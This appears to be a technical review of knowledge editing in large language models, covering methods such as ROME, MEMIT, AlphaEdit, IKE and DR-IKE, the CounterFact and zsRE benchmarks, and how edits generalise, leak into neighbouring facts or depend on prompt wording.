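# Side effects and prompt sensitivity of knowledge editing in large language models

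## What a knowledge edit is and how it is judged

Knowledge editing means changing a language model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Someone supplies the corrected fact, such as the name of a new prime minister or the right date for an event, and an editing method then changes either the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the text the model receives. The field grew quickly, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) counted at least 17 papers on it from 2023 alone in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. From the start, the field has struggled with edits that may work for one wording of a question but fail for another, and that may disturb answers nobody meant to change.

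### From a prompt to an answer

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights that appears in many editing experiments, has 48 of them. In every layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The model adds both results to the vector. After the last layer it multiplies the vector $h$ at the final token by a matrix $W$, which gives one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

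$$P(\text{token } i \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = Wh$$

To write a longer text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs again.

Given "The Louvre is in the city of", a model that has learned the fact will assign a relatively high probability to "Paris". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and the correct token had an average probability of only 27%. An editing method has to shift the model's probability distribution over next tokens, because the model has no table entry for the Louvre to overwrite.

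A model's stored facts can go out of date because its weights stop changing when training ends. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Facts can also be wrong because the training text contains mistakes or includes little about some subjects. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, gave the right constellation for 53% of 289 star names. Retraining a large model to fix a handful of such errors is far too expensive.

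### A fact, an edit and its scope

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. For the Louvre, $s$ is the museum, $r$ is "stands in the city of" and $o$ is Paris. An edit replaces one object by another:

$$(s, r, o^c) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$$

Here $o^c$ is the correct object and $o^*$ the new one, so moving the Louvre to Rome means $o^c$ = Paris and $o^*$ = Rome. Meng and colleagues used false statements in their tests because a model may already give a true correction a fair probability, which makes the edit look easier than it is. They also point out that such edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the answer to "The landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

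Most methods work from a single prompt and its new answer, but users can ask about the Louvre in many ways, and about many other things.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact request | The Louvre is in the city of | Rome |
| Rewording | Where would I go to see the Louvre? | Rome |
| Logical consequence | In which country is the Louvre? | Italy |
| Similar fact | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris, as before |
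| Unrelated text | What team does Messi play for? | As before |

The edit scope is the set of prompts whose answers ought to change. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term in this sense and singles out the cases near the scope's border. "True or false: the Louvre is in Paris" is in scope, even though the right answer after the edit, "false", does not appear in the edit itself. The Eiffel Tower prompt is out of scope because it asks about a different subject, though it otherwise matches the request.

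Which prompts an edit should affect is partly a matter of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown, and they define it through the prompts listed in the training data. Hase and colleagues consider the problem older than language models, because philosophers have never agreed on how to revise a set of beliefs when one of them changes. For example, someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots can't tell from that alone whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from some third country. If an edit places the Louvre in Rome, it is hard to dispute that the museum's country is now Italy. It is less clear whether the *Mona Lisa* is in Rome too, or whether French kings built a palace there or the museum moved last year. A bare edit request leaves these questions open because it comes without a source, a date or a surrounding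 conversation. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's confidence that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. A benchmark that marks answers to such questions as right or wrong therefore relies on its designers' judgement.

Definitions of generalization also differ. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) required an edit to carry over to an "equivalence neighbourhood", which they illustrate with a rewording. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes every question whose answer logically depends on the fact. Two papers can therefore both report generalization but test different things. The standard benchmark scores are based on the narrower definition, which covers only rewordings. The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang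 and colleagues, 2024) lists separate tests for consequences, some under the name "portability".

### Four families of method

The simplest way to edit a model is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new sentence until "Rome" becomes probable after "The Louvre is in the city of". Mitchell and colleagues observe that training on one example tends to overfit, with failures on both rewordings and unrelated prompts. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change. When Meng and colleagues tried both methods on GPT-J, the constrained version preserved similar facts much better, but the share of reworded prompts that favoured the new object fell from 96.6% to 47.9%.

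Locate-then-edit methods pick the layers thought to store a fact and compute a weight change for them. To find these layers, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's vectors until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect. The team models one weight matrix in such an MLP as a memory that maps keys (vectors standing for subjects) to values (vectors carrying their properties). Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes a key for "Louvre", searches for a value that makes "Rome" probable, and changes the matrix in one layer so that the key produces that value. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, and solves for thousands of facts at once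 while balancing them against an estimate of what the layers already store. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had a combined score of 85.8 out of 100, while ROME, which makes its edits one after another, had 50.3.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection step to this family of methods. It estimates the keys of facts to be preserved from 100,000 Wikipedia triples and projects the weight change onto their null space. Multiplying the projected change by any of those keys gives zero, so the layer's output for them does not change. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, the model rated the new object as more likely than the old one on 98.9% of exact prompts, against about 66% with MEMIT. But on prompts about similar facts, the old object remained more likely in only 67.9% of cases, down from 89.5% before editing, so protecting the sampled keys did not protect every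 similar fact. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same figures. It also found that the advantage carries over unevenly to newer model families and that performance declines after around 5,000 edits.

Editor networks are separate neural networks, trained in advance to turn an edit request into a weight change. The best known is MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, which takes the gradient that fine-tuning would use and outputs a more targeted one. According to Meng and colleagues, such networks take hours to days to train and then about a tenth of a second per edit, while ROME needs no training and takes about two seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL. An editor network also works only with the model it was trained for.

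In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and does not change the model's weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as placing an editing prompt that contains the new fact before the user's question, and defines success as the most probable answer changing from the old object to the new one. The method IKE, from *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023), adds demonstrations, which are worked examples of how to treat a new fact. Because in-context editing doesn't change the model, it works even for models available only as an online service, but the edit lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

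Some methods fit none of the four. For example, SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) keeps edits in a memory separate from the model and uses a classifier to check whether a stored edit applies to each question.

### Three measures and their mean

Whatever the family, researchers ask the same three things of an edit.

- Reliability, or efficacy: how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used for the edit.
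- Generalization: how often it gives the new answer to rewordings of that prompt.
- Specificity, or locality: how far answers outside the edit scope stay as they were.

CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, measures these criteria by comparing two probabilities. It tests specificity with neighbourhood prompts about similar facts that the edit should not change.

$$\text{ES} = \text{share of exact prompts with } P(o^*) > P(o^c)$$

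$$\text{PS} = \text{share of reworded prompts with } P(o^*) > P(o^c)$$

$$\text{NS} = \text{share of neighbourhood prompts with } P(o^c) > P(o^*)$$

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{ES}} + \frac{1}{\text{PS}} + \frac{1}{\text{NS}}}$$

The letters stand for efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood score, and $S$ is their harmonic mean. These are the results for GPT-J, with the ordinary average added for contrast:

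| GPT-J | ES | PS | NS | Harmonic mean S | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 | 39.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 69.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

For fine-tuning, the reciprocals of the three scores are 0.0100, 0.0104 and 0.0971. They add up to 0.1175, and dividing 3 by that sum gives a harmonic mean of 25.5. Most of the sum comes from the neighbourhood score, so raising the paraphrase score to 100 would lift the mean by only a tenth of a point, while doubling the neighbourhood score to 20.6 would lift it to 43.5. An ordinary average would be 69, which would hide that the model now prefers the new object for nine in ten of the neighbours too. This fault is called over-editing. In the running example, the model would place the Eiffel Tower and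 Notre-Dame in Rome along with the Louvre.

The unedited model's row is the baseline for the others. Before any edit, GPT-J preferred the correct object on only 83% of neighbourhood prompts, so ROME's 78.9% is a loss of about four points.

Each score is the percentage of prompts on which the desired object is more probable than the other, by any margin. An edit that raises "Rome" to 2% and lowers "Paris" to 1% therefore succeeds, even if the model writes something else. Likewise, a neighbour whose probability for "Paris" falls from 90% to 5% passes as long as "Rome" stays below 5%. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the two probabilities, which can be small. With Knowledge Editor, an early editor network, the new object was more probable on 75.4% of reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL, but its average lead was only 14.6 percentage points.

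### The two standard datasets

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) originally built the older of the two datasets, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), to train systems that extract facts from text. As described in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, they showed crowd workers four sentences about one relation from the database Wikidata, with the subject masked as "x" and the answer underlined, and asked them to write questions about x that those answers would fit. Other workers then tried to answer the questions, and the team discarded templates that failed too often. This left 1,192 templates, such as "What did x do for a living?", covering 120 relations. The team filled in names to produce over 30 million examples.

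Editing researchers adopted zsRE in 2021. Each record in their version has a question with its answer, a rewording of that question and an unrelated question. In one record, the main question is what year the Panzer 58 was commissioned (1958), the rewording is a clumsier question about its launch, and the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. Suresh and Hariharan trace the rewordings to back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back). The facts in zsRE are true. Its scoring is stricter than CounterFact's because the right answer has to be the most probable of all possible answers. When an answer has several tokens, the result also depends on whether the model generates them freely or is given the correct earlier tokens at each step (teacher forcing).

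zsRE is a weak test of specificity. It pairs each edit with a randomly chosen unrelated question, and an edit about the Panzer 58 is unlikely to affect an answer about an Australian strike. Unedited GPT-2 XL also answers only 24.2% of these questions correctly, so for most of them there is no correct answer that an edit could damage. In tests by Meng and colleagues, every method scored between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing. Plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's score by only one point on zsRE, but it lowered the model's CounterFact neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 40.4.

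CounterFact contains 21,919 records designed to test edits where damage is likely. Each starts from a true triple in ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings per relation. Meng and colleagues draw the false object from other triples with the same relation, so a city replaces a city. One phrasing becomes the edit request and two others become the reworded prompts. For the neighbourhood prompts, they query Wikidata for other subjects that share the relation and the original object, and sample ten prompts about them. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and its neighbours include a bank, a broadcaster and a football club with headquarters in Ankara. Some reworded prompts also contain unrelated text. In a record about the American football player Percy Snow, a sentence about the Indomalayan realm comes right before the question, so the prompt tests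 resistance to distraction as well as rewording.

The three standard scores in each dataset do not measure logical consequences, the third row of the Louvre table. CounterFact comes closest with its generation prompts, which have the edited model continue a sentence, such as one about the restaurants around Gazi University's headquarters. The benchmark then compares the continuation's vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles on subjects that really have the new property. A passage full of words associated with Glasgow scores well even if its claims contradict each other.

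## Editing a fact by writing it in the prompt

A large language model tends to follow the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and in-context editing builds on it. The simplest version of in-context editing uses no examples. Someone just writes the new fact, such as "The Louvre is in the city of Rome", above the question.

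Ce Zheng and colleagues tested this fact-only prompt as a baseline in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, the paper that presented IKE (in-context knowledge editing). They used GPT-J and the first 2,000 records of CounterFact. The new object became more probable than the old one on 99.7% of exact prompts and 91.0% of rewordings, but specificity fell from 83.2% to 37.9%. They conclude that the model copies the object from the prompt. IKE adds demonstrations of when to copy it and when not to.

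### How IKE builds its prompt

Every demonstration follows one template. It states a new fact $f$, then gives a question or unfinished sentence $x$ with its answer $y$:

$$T(f, x, y) = \text{New Fact: } f.\ \text{ Prompt: } x\ y$$

There are three kinds of demonstration, which differ in how $x$ relates to $f$.

- Copy: $x$ has the same wording as the new fact, and $y$ is the new object.
- Update: $x$ rewords the fact, and $y$ is again the new object.
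- Retain: $x$ lies outside the edit scope, and $y$ is its original answer.

In the paper's example, the new fact is that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz instead of opera. The copy demonstration repeats the sentence stating this fact, and the update demonstration reads "Sylvano Bussotti performs jazz". The retain demonstration is about another musician and reads "The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is violin." It mislabels an instrument as a genre because IKE builds its demonstrations from CounterFact records, including their errors.

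The demonstrations for an edit come from records about other facts. IKE chooses and arranges them as follows.

1. It sets aside the 2,000 test records, which leaves 19,919 to draw on.
2. A small pretrained sentence encoder turns each of these records into a vector. Its input is the record's prompt together with the old and the new answer.
3. The encoder does the same for the fact to be edited, and IKE picks the 32 records whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it, meaning that they point in the most similar direction.
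4. The records become copy, update and retain demonstrations in the ratio 1:3:4, so a full prompt has 4, 12 and 16 of them. A fixed pattern spreads the three kinds evenly through the prompt.
5. The demonstrations run from the least to the most similar, so the closest one stands right before the edit itself.

GPT-2 XL accepts only 1,024 tokens, so it gets 16 demonstrations instead of 32. A miniature prompt for the Louvre, with one demonstration of each kind, could look like this:

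```
New Fact: The Colosseum is in the city of Madrid.
Prompt: The Colosseum is in the city of Madrid.

New Fact: The Prado is in the city of Vienna.
Prompt: To visit the Prado, you have to travel to Vienna.

New Fact: Big Ben is in the city of Oslo.
Prompt: Tower Bridge is in the city of London.

New Fact: The Louvre is in the city of Rome.
Prompt: The Eiffel Tower is in the city of
```

The right continuation is "Paris", because the new fact concerns one landmark and the question asks about another, as in the Big Ben demonstration. If the last line asked about the Louvre, the right continuation would be "Rome", as in the Colosseum and Prado demonstrations.

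IKE places the new fact $f$ and a set of demonstrations $C$ before the question $x$, so the probability of an answer $y$ becomes $P(y \mid x, f, C)$. For a question in the edit scope, the aim is to maximize $P(o^* \mid x, f, C)$. For any other question, the aim is to keep $P(y \mid x, f, C)$ close to $P(y \mid x)$, the probability without the editing prompt. IKE does not optimize either quantity. It relies on the model to infer from the demonstrations which questions are in the edit scope.

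### Results on GPT-J and OPT-175B

Zheng and colleagues compared IKE with fine-tuning, MEND and ROME. They put "Prompt:" before each question when running these baselines, so their figures differ slightly from those Meng and colleagues published. They also removed the unrelated sentences that precede some of CounterFact's reworded prompts, so their generalization scores measure performance on reworded prompts without distracting text.

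| Model and method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity | Harmonic mean | Average lead on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 28.7 | −48.6 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-J, fact only | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 | −2.8 |
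| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 | 35.2 |
| OPT-175B, no edit | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 | 18.7 | 8.4 |
| OPT-175B, fact only | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 | −7.8 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 45.5 |

The last column gives the average lead of the correct object over the new one on neighbourhood prompts, in percentage points.

On GPT-J, IKE comes within two points of ROME's harmonic mean without changing any weights. The paper also reports a 30-point gain in specificity over ROME, but that gain is in the last column, which measures the correct object's average lead for the neighbours. ROME is 1.5 points ahead on the usual neighbourhood score. IKE also raised the correct object's average lead from 7.4 points to 35.2. A larger lead is welcome, but the stated aim was to keep the probabilities close to those of the unedited model.

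OPT-175B is an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights, and the team considered ROME too computationally demanding to run on it. Stating the fact alone damaged neighbouring facts slightly more on OPT-175B than on GPT-J. With the demonstrations, specificity was 1.8 points below the unedited model's, compared with 6.2 points below on GPT-J. Across five models from 1.5 to 175 billion weights, IKE's specificity rose from 72.0 to 85.1, with one small dip. Larger models get more of the neighbouring facts right even before editing, which explains part of the rise. Size isn't the only factor, since the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, which is close to GPT-J in size, reached 83.7.

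Some later reruns on newer models gave weaker results. In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured 76% reliability, 67% generalization and 76% specificity for plain IKE on Llama 3.1 8B. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports 78%, 68% and 52% on Llama 3.2 3B. These tests used only 100 and 300 edits, but the gap from the original 100% reliability is too wide to be due to chance.

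### How the demonstrations set the edit scope

To find out which parts of the prompt matter, Zheng and colleagues removed or scrambled them one at a time on GPT-J.

| Version of IKE | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| 16 demonstrations | 100 | 91.7 | 73.6 |
| 8 demonstrations | 100 | 85.6 | 71.7 |
| 4 demonstrations | 99.6 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
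| No copy demonstrations | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| No update demonstrations | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| No retain demonstrations | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| Randomly chosen demonstrations | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| Random order | 100 | 95.4 | 75.1 |

Removing the retain demonstrations did the most harm. The remaining examples all fit one rule, to repeat the object of the latest new fact, and GPT-J followed it almost everywhere. Specificity fell to 11.5%, compared with 37.9% for the fact-only prompt, so a one-sided set of examples was worse for the neighbours than no examples.

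Without the update demonstrations, the prompt supports a narrower rule, in which the model gives the new object only when the question repeats the fact's own wording. Reliability stayed at 100%, but the edit failed on about a quarter of the rewordings. Specificity was 83.4%, almost the same as in the unedited model. The copy demonstrations had little effect, presumably because a model can repeat a word from its prompt without being shown examples.

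GPT-J therefore seems to have no fixed scope for a new fact. The scope depends on the demonstrations in the prompt, and leaving out one kind changes it. The number of demonstrations also affects the scope. With four, the prompt achieves three quarters of IKE's gain in specificity over the fact-only prompt, but generalization falls from 91.0% to 83.5%. The team's explanation is that the model has begun to check whether a question falls under the edit and at first wrongly excludes some that do. With more demonstrations, both scores improve.

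When the demonstrations were chosen at random, specificity fell to 45.0%, even though the prompt still contained all three kinds. This result is harder to interpret. If GPT-J had learned a general rule, such as "answer as before when the subject differs", examples about any topic should have worked. It evidently needs examples that resemble the edit.

IKE may also raise the probability of the correct answer to neighbourhood prompts simply because its own prompt contains that answer several times. The encoder's input includes the old answer, so for an edit that moves something out of Paris, the retriever will tend to find other records about things in Paris. The retain demonstrations from those records end in "Paris", which is also the correct answer to every neighbourhood prompt in the test. This would fit the jump in the correct object's average lead from 7.4 to 35.2 points. The ablations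 don't separate this effect from a real ability to recognise the edit's scope, and outside a benchmark the neighbouring questions would not all share one answer.

Randomly ordering the demonstrations lowered specificity by 1.9 points and left generalization almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the retrieved examples are all so similar to the edit that their order hardly matters, and that the attention modules can attend to any of them.

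In 100 cases, the team also replaced the usual one-sentence fact with a Wikipedia passage in which they had swapped the old object for the new one. IKE scored 75 on the edited prompts and 73 on the neighbours, while the fact-only prompt scored 65 and 64. The demonstrations still helped, but a quarter of the edits failed even on the prompts they were meant for. Real corrections are more likely to come as news articles than as template sentences, so this small test may be closer to ordinary use than the main one.

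### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are all about other subjects, but an edit to the Louvre's city can also leak into other facts about the Louvre itself. The model might, for example, complete "The Louvre is named after" with "Rome". Zheng and colleagues tested for such leaks with a ratio that they took from earlier work on contrastive knowledge assessment (CKA):

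$$\text{CKA} = \frac{P(o^* \mid s, r)}{\text{average of } P(o^* \mid s, r') \text{ over other relations } r'}$$

A high ratio means the new object is probable after the edited relation and much less probable after other relations of the same subject. A ratio near 1 means the model is now about as likely to output "Rome" after any other statement about the Louvre as after the edited one.

| Method on GPT-J | Average CKA ratio | Edits with a ratio below 1.1 |
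|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.8 | 19.5% |
| ROME | 1.7 | 24.1% |
| IKE | 2.1 | 1.7% |
| Fact only | 2.3 | 1.0% |

Both prompting methods did far better than the two that change weights. The fact-only prompt did slightly better than IKE, although IKE had done better on neighbourhood prompts. This may be because IKE's retain demonstrations, which come from CounterFact, are about other subjects, so none of them shows a different question about the edited subject. The ratio can also miss side effects. The team found that edits raise the new object's probability after the other relations too, and a ratio of 2 can hide such a rise if the probability after the edited relation rises more.

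### What becomes of the old answer

An edit usually lowers the probability of the old object as well as raising that of the new one. Zheng and colleagues counted an old fact as forgotten when the probability of its object fell by more than half. By that measure, GPT-J forgot 99.3% of the old facts with ROME, 94.1% with fine-tuning, 64.1% with the fact-only prompt and 50.5% with IKE.

A low rate can be good or bad, depending on the edit. An old answer that was a mistake should disappear, and a model that still gives it half its former probability may return to it in longer text. But when a fact has changed over time, the old answer is still true of the past. For example, a model updated from Donald Trump to Joe Biden as president should still give the right answer for 2017.

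The team built a test of such cases from 2,067 dated facts in the TempLAMA dataset, covering sports teams, public offices and employers. It applied versions of a fact in chronological order, for instance Obama as US president for 2010, Trump for 2017 and Biden for 2021, and then asked about the earliest. The score is the probability of the earliest answer after all the edits, divided by its probability right after the first edit. IKE scored 88.0% and ROME 0.08%.

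The set-up of this comparison favours IKE. When the model is asked about 2010, the prompt still contains the sentence about 2010, so the model only has to find it and ignore the later ones. ROME has to fit all the versions into the same layer. The result still shows a practical advantage of text, since you can add a new version without overwriting the old one if the prompt has room for both.

### Unchanged weights, changed answers

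*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* argues that in-context editing avoids the side effects of changing a model's weights because it leaves them unchanged. This is true of the model itself. Deleting the editing prompt returns every answer to exactly the probability it had before, so a bad edit is easy to undo and the model does not degrade, however many edits are made.

An editing prompt also leaves the original fact in the model's weights, which is why the edit can be reversed. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes "reversal tokens", which are learned through training and added to an edited prompt. They make the model ignore the editing text and answer from its weights again. This can counter someone who slips false facts into a prompt.

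However, the editing prompt can worsen the answers users see while it is present. The fact-only prompt lowered GPT-J's specificity by 45 points without changing any weights. IKE recovers most of that loss on CounterFact, but less on some other tests.

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reran IKE on Llama-2-7B with the zsRE dataset. Reliability was 99.6% and generalization 99.2%, but specificity was only 64.1%. The specificity previously published for the same combination in EasyEdit, a widely used editing framework, was 69.2%. These numbers are not comparable with CounterFact's neighbourhood score, but zsRE's unrelated questions are an easy test for weight edits, and ROME scored 98.4% in the same rerun. IKE places a long block of demonstrations before every question, which can influence the answer whatever the topic.

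Results are similar on *UniEdit* (2025), a larger and newer benchmark with 311,000 edits drawn from Wikidata across 25 fields of knowledge. Its generalization test covers much more than simple rewordings. The benchmark measures specificity by checking whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same after the edit.

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
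| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |

IKE had the best generalization of the seven methods in the test and the lowest specificity. A method without side effects would score close to 100 on specificity, and the two locate-then-edit methods came much nearer to that than IKE did, though a changed answer is not always worse, since the unedited model may have been wrong. The gap between IKE's generalization and specificity was even wider in models that handle images as well as text. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (2024) found that IKE averaged 88.6% generalization and 26.8% specificity in such models.

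The damage can go beyond single facts. Hossain and Kagal also used IKE to make a model withhold what it had learned about a set of invented authors. One version replaced every answer about them with the word "dummy". The team then asked the model about the real world and compared its replies with the correct answers using ROUGE, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.875 without edits to 0.226 with IKE. More sensible replacement answers did less harm, and the score was 0.821 when the replacements were plausible but false.

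The sample outputs suggest that the model continued the pattern of the demonstrations instead of answering the question. When the team asked which genre an invented author mainly writes in, the model produced another block in IKE's format, with a "New Fact" line and a "Prompt" line, instead of the single word "dummy". Probability scores can miss this kind of failure. On the same real-world questions, the average probability score for the correct answer was 0.456 with IKE, slightly higher than the 0.414 of a reference model that had never seen the authors in question.

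How much this matters in practice depends on when the editing prompt is present. Specificity tests include it even with questions unrelated to the edit. A system that added the prompt only to relevant questions would leave answers to the others unchanged, but it would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

### How long an edit lasts and how many fit

An in-context edit lasts only as long as its text stays in the prompt. The model goes back to placing the Louvre in Paris in a new conversation without the Louvre sentence, or in a long one where the software has cut the beginning to save space. Whoever runs the system has to supply the text every time. The method is also unsuitable for removing private or dangerous information because, as Hossain and Kagal point out, IKE leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a user with access to the model itself can still extract it.

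Writing a fact in the prompt also uses part of the model's context window. GPT-J accepts 2,048 tokens, and IKE uses up to 32 demonstrations for a single fact. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but longer prompts still take more time to process. In tests by Nafee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.5 seconds to answer with IKE and 2.0 seconds with a short prompt containing only the fact.

Several edits in one prompt can also interfere with each other. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) tested IKE on zsRE with limited context length. When the number of edits rose from one to ten, reliability stayed above 99%, but generalization fell from 84.9% to 77.9%, while specificity rose from 65.6% to 69.5%. Ten edits are very few for a method meant to keep a model up to date, and locate-then-edit methods work with thousands.

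Zheng and colleagues propose storing edits in an external memory and retrieving the relevant one for each question, much as SERAC does. The prompt would hold only one fact with its demonstrations, and a question that matches no stored edit would go to the model unchanged. This would ease the shortage of prompt space and reduce the harm to unrelated answers, but every edit would depend on the search. The model will still answer "Paris" if the search misses a question about the Louvre, and the prompt will include an irrelevant edit if the search wrongly matches a question about the Eiffel Tower.

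## Why in-context edits depend on the choice and wording of the context

An in-context edit adds a new fact to the prompt but leaves the old one in the weights. If the edit places the Louvre in Rome, for example, the weights still encode Paris. The edit can fail because the model gives its stored answer, or because it applies the new fact to a question outside the edit scope, such as one about the Eiffel Tower. Prompt changes that reduce one kind of failure often increase the other.

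Some stored answers are much harder to override than others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, took questions that a model answered correctly from memory, wrote a context supporting a different answer, and had the model choose between the two. These are the results for Qwen2.5 72B on questions from the MuSiQue dataset:

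| Property of the context or fact | Model chose the context's answer |
|---|---|
| New answer of the same kind as the old one | 69.9% |
| New answer of a different kind | 23.7% |
| Context of one sentence | 57.3% |
| Context of one paragraph with supporting detail | 36.3% |
| Subject rare in a large text collection | 53.0% |
| Subject common in that collection | 40.0% |

Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern. Surprisingly, a paragraph of evidence and argument persuaded both models less often than a bare sentence. Larger models also held to their stored answers more than smaller ones did. The study examined context use in general, included no demonstrations in its prompts, and didn't test whether answers about other facts stayed the same.

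A small change to the prompt can affect whether a model relies on an in-context edit or on its weights. In GPT-2 XL, adding the marker that normally opens a text seems to make the model more likely to ignore an IKE edit. *How to Make LLMs Forget* examined 100 such prompts and suggests that the marker shifts the model's attention from the editing text to the question.

### DR-IKE: training a retriever to make edits succeed

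IKE picks demonstrations by similarity and uses the same number of copy, update and retain demonstrations for every edit. Nafee and colleagues argue that hard and easy edits need different demonstrations, and that too many retain demonstrations can push the model back to its stored answer. Their method, DR-IKE, also chooses copy and update demonstrations by similarity, but trains a small network to choose the retain demonstrations. The language model stays frozen, and the network is trained using only the language model's answers.

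1. A sentence encoder collects a pool of candidate retain examples.
2. The network scores the candidates, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. DR-IKE builds a prompt with the most probable candidate, then one with the top two, and so on. It leaves out candidates whose probability is below a threshold.
4. The language model answers the edited question with each prompt. The reward $r_t$ is $+1$ if it gives the new answer and $-1$ if it doesn't.
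5. If adding an example turns a right answer into a wrong one, the threshold rises, so later prompts will contain fewer examples.
6. The network adjusts its scores to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t r_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of choosing example $a_t$ given the question and the examples already chosen. Reducing the loss makes an example more likely to be chosen if the edit succeeded after the example was added, and less likely if the edit failed.

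Nafee and colleagues trained the network on 300 CounterFact edits and tested it on 100 others. They also tried a simpler version that ranks the retain examples and always keeps the top half.

| Model and method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IKE | 76 | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top half | 86 | 71 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DR-IKE | 89 | 81 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, IKE | 69 | 52 | 57 |
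| Gemini 2.0 Flash, DR-IKE | 91 | 83 | 46 |

On Llama, DR-IKE kept an average of three retain examples per prompt, compared with IKE's 16, and cut answering time from 6.5 to 3.8 seconds.

In one of the team's cases, the model prompted with IKE's fixed examples gave the new answer to the original question but not to a paraphrase. DR-IKE used the same copy and update demonstrations with different retain examples, and its prompt worked for both wordings. In another case, IKE failed on both wordings, probably because some of its retain examples were about languages while the edit was about a place. DR-IKE selected only examples about places and succeeded on both. Retain examples are meant to protect other facts, but they can also determine whether the edit itself works. Two chosen cases can't show how often this happens, but the 14-point rise in generalization on Llama suggests that it isn't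 rare.

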